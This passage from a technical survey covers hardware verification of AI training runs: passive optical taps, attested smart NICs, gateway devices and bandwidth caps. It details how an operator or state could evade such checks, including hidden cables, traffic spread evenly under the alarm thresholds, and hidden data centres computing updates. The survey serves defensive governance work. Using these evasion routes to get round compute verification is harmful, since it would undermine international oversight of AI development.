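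The auditor can check a small sample. If an error affects 1% of the entries in a table of results, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 entries misses it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The rerun has to match the original results bit for bit, which GPUs normally don't do because the order of their additions varies. Making them do so accounts for most of the 2–10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the protocol to add to the cost of training.

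The witness can be either a passive tap that the auditor owns or an attested smart NIC. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see smart NICs as a way to start on existing clusters, but want taps everywhere in the long run. They consider taps necessary for any regime that has to hold against well-resourced adversaries. A smart NIC's evidence depends on firmware and keys, so it is weaker against an adversary who can subvert the firmware or the supply chain.

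They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of training. By their account, nobody has demonstrated this for a language model in the number formats GPUs use, even for a model with a million parameters. The smart NIC also needs a protocol for sending a continuous stream of signed hashes and for replacing and revoking keys. BlueField has the basic signing and attestation functions, but nobody has specified the protocol.

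### Connections and cables

One open problem includes a suggestion that is close to an attachment statement. RDMA data travels between *queue pairs*, the numbered endpoints of connections between network cards. Software on the developer's host decides which queue pairs carry which data, and the auditor has no reason to trust that software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the tap or the smart NIC could publish its own version of this assignment, and that the auditor could reject the run if that version differs from the developer's.

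Such a report could show which cards are exchanging data. It wouldn't show where their cables go, because a connection between two queue pairs can cross any number of switches. The list of connections may be more useful than a cable map for measuring the size of a running job, but the verifier still needs to know about the cables to enforce a limit on what the operator could connect later.

A signed map of cables would also help with the protocol's assumption that the auditor can observe every link between servers. The developer has little to gain from hiding a link in a declared run, because the rerun would produce messages that the witness never recorded. But a hidden link is very useful to the developer in an undeclared run, where nobody asks it to explain any messages.

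### Hashing at 400 Gb/s

The smart NIC in this protocol has to hash traffic as fast as it arrives. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested a BlueField-3 and found it too slow. No hash function tested on its 16 Arm cores reached the target of 400 Gb/s. The card's encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s, 41% of the target, at every packet size.

Memory bandwidth was the bottleneck, because each frame has to go from the card's memory to the encryption engine and back. NVIDIA advertises authentication at 400 Gb/s for packets processed as they pass through the card, but software then receives only a pass or fail result for each packet, not the hash. BlueField-3 also lacks an engine for SHA hashes, though the protocol uses SHA-256 for network data.

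Existing smart NICs are therefore realistic only for links with light traffic or for a sample of the packets. Amodo Design suggests that a card with 32 to 64 cores might be fast enough. BlueField-4 has 64 cores, but it also has to handle 800 Gb/s.

Taps have the same problem, because a device behind the tap has to hash whatever the tap copies. Amodo Design's test server, with a 32-core AMD processor, kept up with nearly 400 Gb/s when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were much smaller. Monitoring the 128 GPU servers in NVIDIA's largest B300 design would take about 2,300 test servers like this one, one per link. Amodo Design concludes that some verification plans will probably need programmable or custom chips, which it has yet to test.

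The same cores could easily sign attachment statements, which are small and infrequent.

### Taps that neither side has to trust

Baker and colleagues count network taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification, and give flexHEG as an example of that layer. Separate devices are attractive mainly because a verifier could add some versions to AI chips with poor security, and because engineers could design them for security from the start. A verifier that relied on features inside the chips would have to deal with untrusted suppliers and perhaps replace insecure chips. But both sides would have to vet the taps, and confirming from captured traffic that a cluster ran *only* the declared job is an unsolved research problem.

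Two rival states may never agree that a particular chip is safe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique could rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. The paper's *Secure Gateway Device* therefore contains no processor that both sides must trust. It sits where the data centre's network meets the outside world.

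1. The operator removes the internet encryption from an incoming packet and passes the packet to the device.
2. A component called a warden rewrites header fields that could carry a hidden message and changes the packet's timing. Where a field has to be random, the two sides generate the value together, so neither can choose it.
3. The device hashes the packet's contents and sends the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents.
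4. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. Optical isolators prevent the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

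Outgoing packets go through the device in the opposite direction. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

Two related designs also work without hardware that both sides trust. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, too, the verifier receives only signed hashes, while the prover stores the evidence. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a verifier's interlock on all traffic from the prover's compute nodes. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts the output. If the computation predicts almost every token, the prover has little room to smuggle out the results of hidden work.

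The gateway makes it hard to get results out of the building, but it doesn't stop an undeclared run inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say taps on the scale-out network could add protection. The gateway also gives no evidence about groups of 128 accelerators in the same hall, because traffic between groups never reaches the edge of the building. The gateway doesn't need a map of the internal wiring, but it needs physical monitoring to ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the site.

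### What taps cost and where they work

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. The cost of taps inside the cluster is harder to judge. According to Cankaya's newsletter, nacicankaya, someone still has to assess whether manufacturers could make enough fast tap hardware in time. As a rough threshold, Petrie and Aarne consider verification hardware a significant burden if it adds 1–2% to costs in typical scenarios, or 5% if regulations require it.

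A splitter that diverts half the light from a link leaves the switch with half its normal signal. One that diverts a tenth hardly affects the switch, but the tap may need an amplifier. nacicankaya lists this tradeoff as an unresolved question, along with how to tap cables that spread their data over several lanes and how to sample many links without a large number of optical circuit switches.

Operators often use copper cables for short links between a server and a nearby switch, and passive splitters don't work on these links or on NVLink. The verifier could ask the operator to replace the copper with fibre. Otherwise it would need an active tap, which retransmits the signal, and the operator would have to trust the tap's electronics in its own data path. A network card can report its neighbour over copper or fibre.

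### A bandwidth cap on four GPUs

A verifier can check a cap on bandwidth by counting bytes, without hashes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had earlier worked out such caps with Thiergart, supervised the project. Their cluster had two Microsoft Azure servers, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. Software on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds.

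| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B; a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral | About 2–3 GB/s |
| Training designed to evade the cap | Llama 3.1 8B, synchronised every 500 steps | Occasional bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text generation | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

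Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s, eight times Scher and Thiergart's illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s, and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. These limits separated training from inference, except that loading a model before inference also exceeded 1 MB/s. The verifier could allow rare bursts, or require the operator to load models from a server that the verifier trusts.

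The two limits are not fully consistent. Two gigabytes an hour averages 560 KB/s, so an image service that stayed at its 700 KB/s peak for an hour would send 2.5 GB and cause a false alarm.

The evasion test used DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and synchronise only occasionally. It reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the alarm caught it because the servers sent their data in bursts. An operator could spread the same 100 GB evenly, stay just under 2 GB an hour and trigger neither alarm. The transfers would then take about 50 hours, compared with about 1.4 hours for the ordinary run to move its 10 TB at 2 GB/s, so training would be roughly 35 times slower. That slowdown is still a strong deterrent, even though the alarms would miss the evasion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their evasion attempt as naive and call for more adversarial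 testing.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 Gb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 1.7 MB/s per GPU. This is looser than the MIRI prototype's 0.5 MB/s per GPU and leaves room for heavy image traffic. The design also sends users' requests to racks at random, so that one rack can't reliably pass work to another. Lucid Computing claims that covertly training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times its estimate of the largest current models, would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. An AI model produced the analysis behind this figure, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The cap alone would not stop smaller runs, since Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth version of the Llama 405B run, scaled to the speed of a Vera Rubin rack, needs about 1 Gb/s.

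Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict with any cap, because it consists largely of inference. *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training* suggests that developers could use 95% of their computing power, under verification, to generate the model's practice attempts, and the other 5%, in a hidden data centre, to compute the updates. They would have to keep sending new weights to the monitored servers. For a model the size of Llama 405B, each copy is 810 GB, which takes over nine days to send at 1 MB/s but under two hours at 1 Gb/s. The essay concludes that developers could probably work around such limits. A map of the monitored cluster would not reveal the scheme, because the cluster's wiring would match the declaration.

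### Putting the cap in the card

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the prover's own servers run the software that counts the bytes. They say an attestation would have to show that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with the figures. These two requirements closely match the premises that all outside traffic passes through attested cards and that the prover cannot control what the cards report.

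A DPU could protect the figures from the host. The card's hardware counts every byte, so an operator couldn't hide a burst between two 15-second samples. The card could also cap a port's speed at a fixed level. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of a server tray. But an operator who administers the card could raise the limit, and a limit on the BlueField-3 in a B300 server would not affect the server's eight SuperNICs.

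The verifier also has to decide which links to limit, because data should flow at full speed inside a declared group of 128 accelerators and be capped only at the group's boundary. Attachment statements, unlike byte counts, show which side of the boundary the other end of a cable is on. This may be their best use in this kind of scheme. If a card connects directly to a switch outside its group, the card can apply the cap. If the whole group shares its own leaf switches, the boundary is on the cables from those switches to the rest of the network, and the switches have to apply the cap.

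### Comparing cards and taps

| | Attested network card | Separate tap |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The manufacturer, the firmware and whoever administers the card | Its own equipment, and the seals and cameras around it |
| Coverage | All traffic through the card for a cap, but only part of it for hashing; no NVLink | Traffic on the tapped cable; NVLink only with special hardware |
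| Cost | Low where the operator already has suitable cards | Modest for a demonstration gateway; uncertain for taps throughout a cluster |
| Time to deploy | Basic attestation apparently works now; attachment statements need new software and firmware | A few months for a demonstration gateway; longer for taps throughout a cluster |
| Against a state | Weak if the state can steal keys, exploit firmware or put pressure on the manufacturer | Stronger, but the state can run another cable around it |

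The argument for taps is strongest when the prover is a state. A state can buy as many BlueField cards as it likes and study them for years, and a single undisclosed flaw could let it compromise every card in the country. A passive splitter has no firmware to exploit, and the verifier can build the equipment that receives the copied signal.

A supporter of cards could reply that taps are also in the prover's building. A cluster can have thousands of cables, and someone has to install a tap on each one, guard it and replace it when it fails. The verifier knows where it put each tap but not whether the operator has since added a cable without one, so taps depend on a complete list of links, as cards do. Cards can help keep that list current by reporting changes every day.

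Cards also protect confidentiality better than taps, at least for questions about wiring. An attachment statement reveals only how the operator has arranged its network. A tap inside the cluster receives gradients and other valuable data, so the operator will worry about what the verifier could extract. Designs that send the verifier only hashes reduce this worry, but the operator must then store the original data for as long as the verifier may ask for it.

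A network card and a tap on the same cable can interfere with each other's work as witnesses. MACsec prevents a relay from diverting a card's data to another switch, but it also encrypts the data that a tap would record. For encrypted links inside a data centre, Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing the encrypted traffic and having the operator keep the keys, so that a secure facility could decrypt the traffic later. A passive splitter wouldn't disturb the timing checks that detect relays, but an active tap is a kind of relay, so the verifier would have to allow for its delay.

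A verifier with a limited budget could collect attachment statements from every card and install taps only where the map shows a link that leaves a declared group. That would probably be a good tradeoff for checking a cloud company under domestic law. If the verifier were checking a state that might have forged the map, it would have to inspect the cables itself before deciding where to put the taps.
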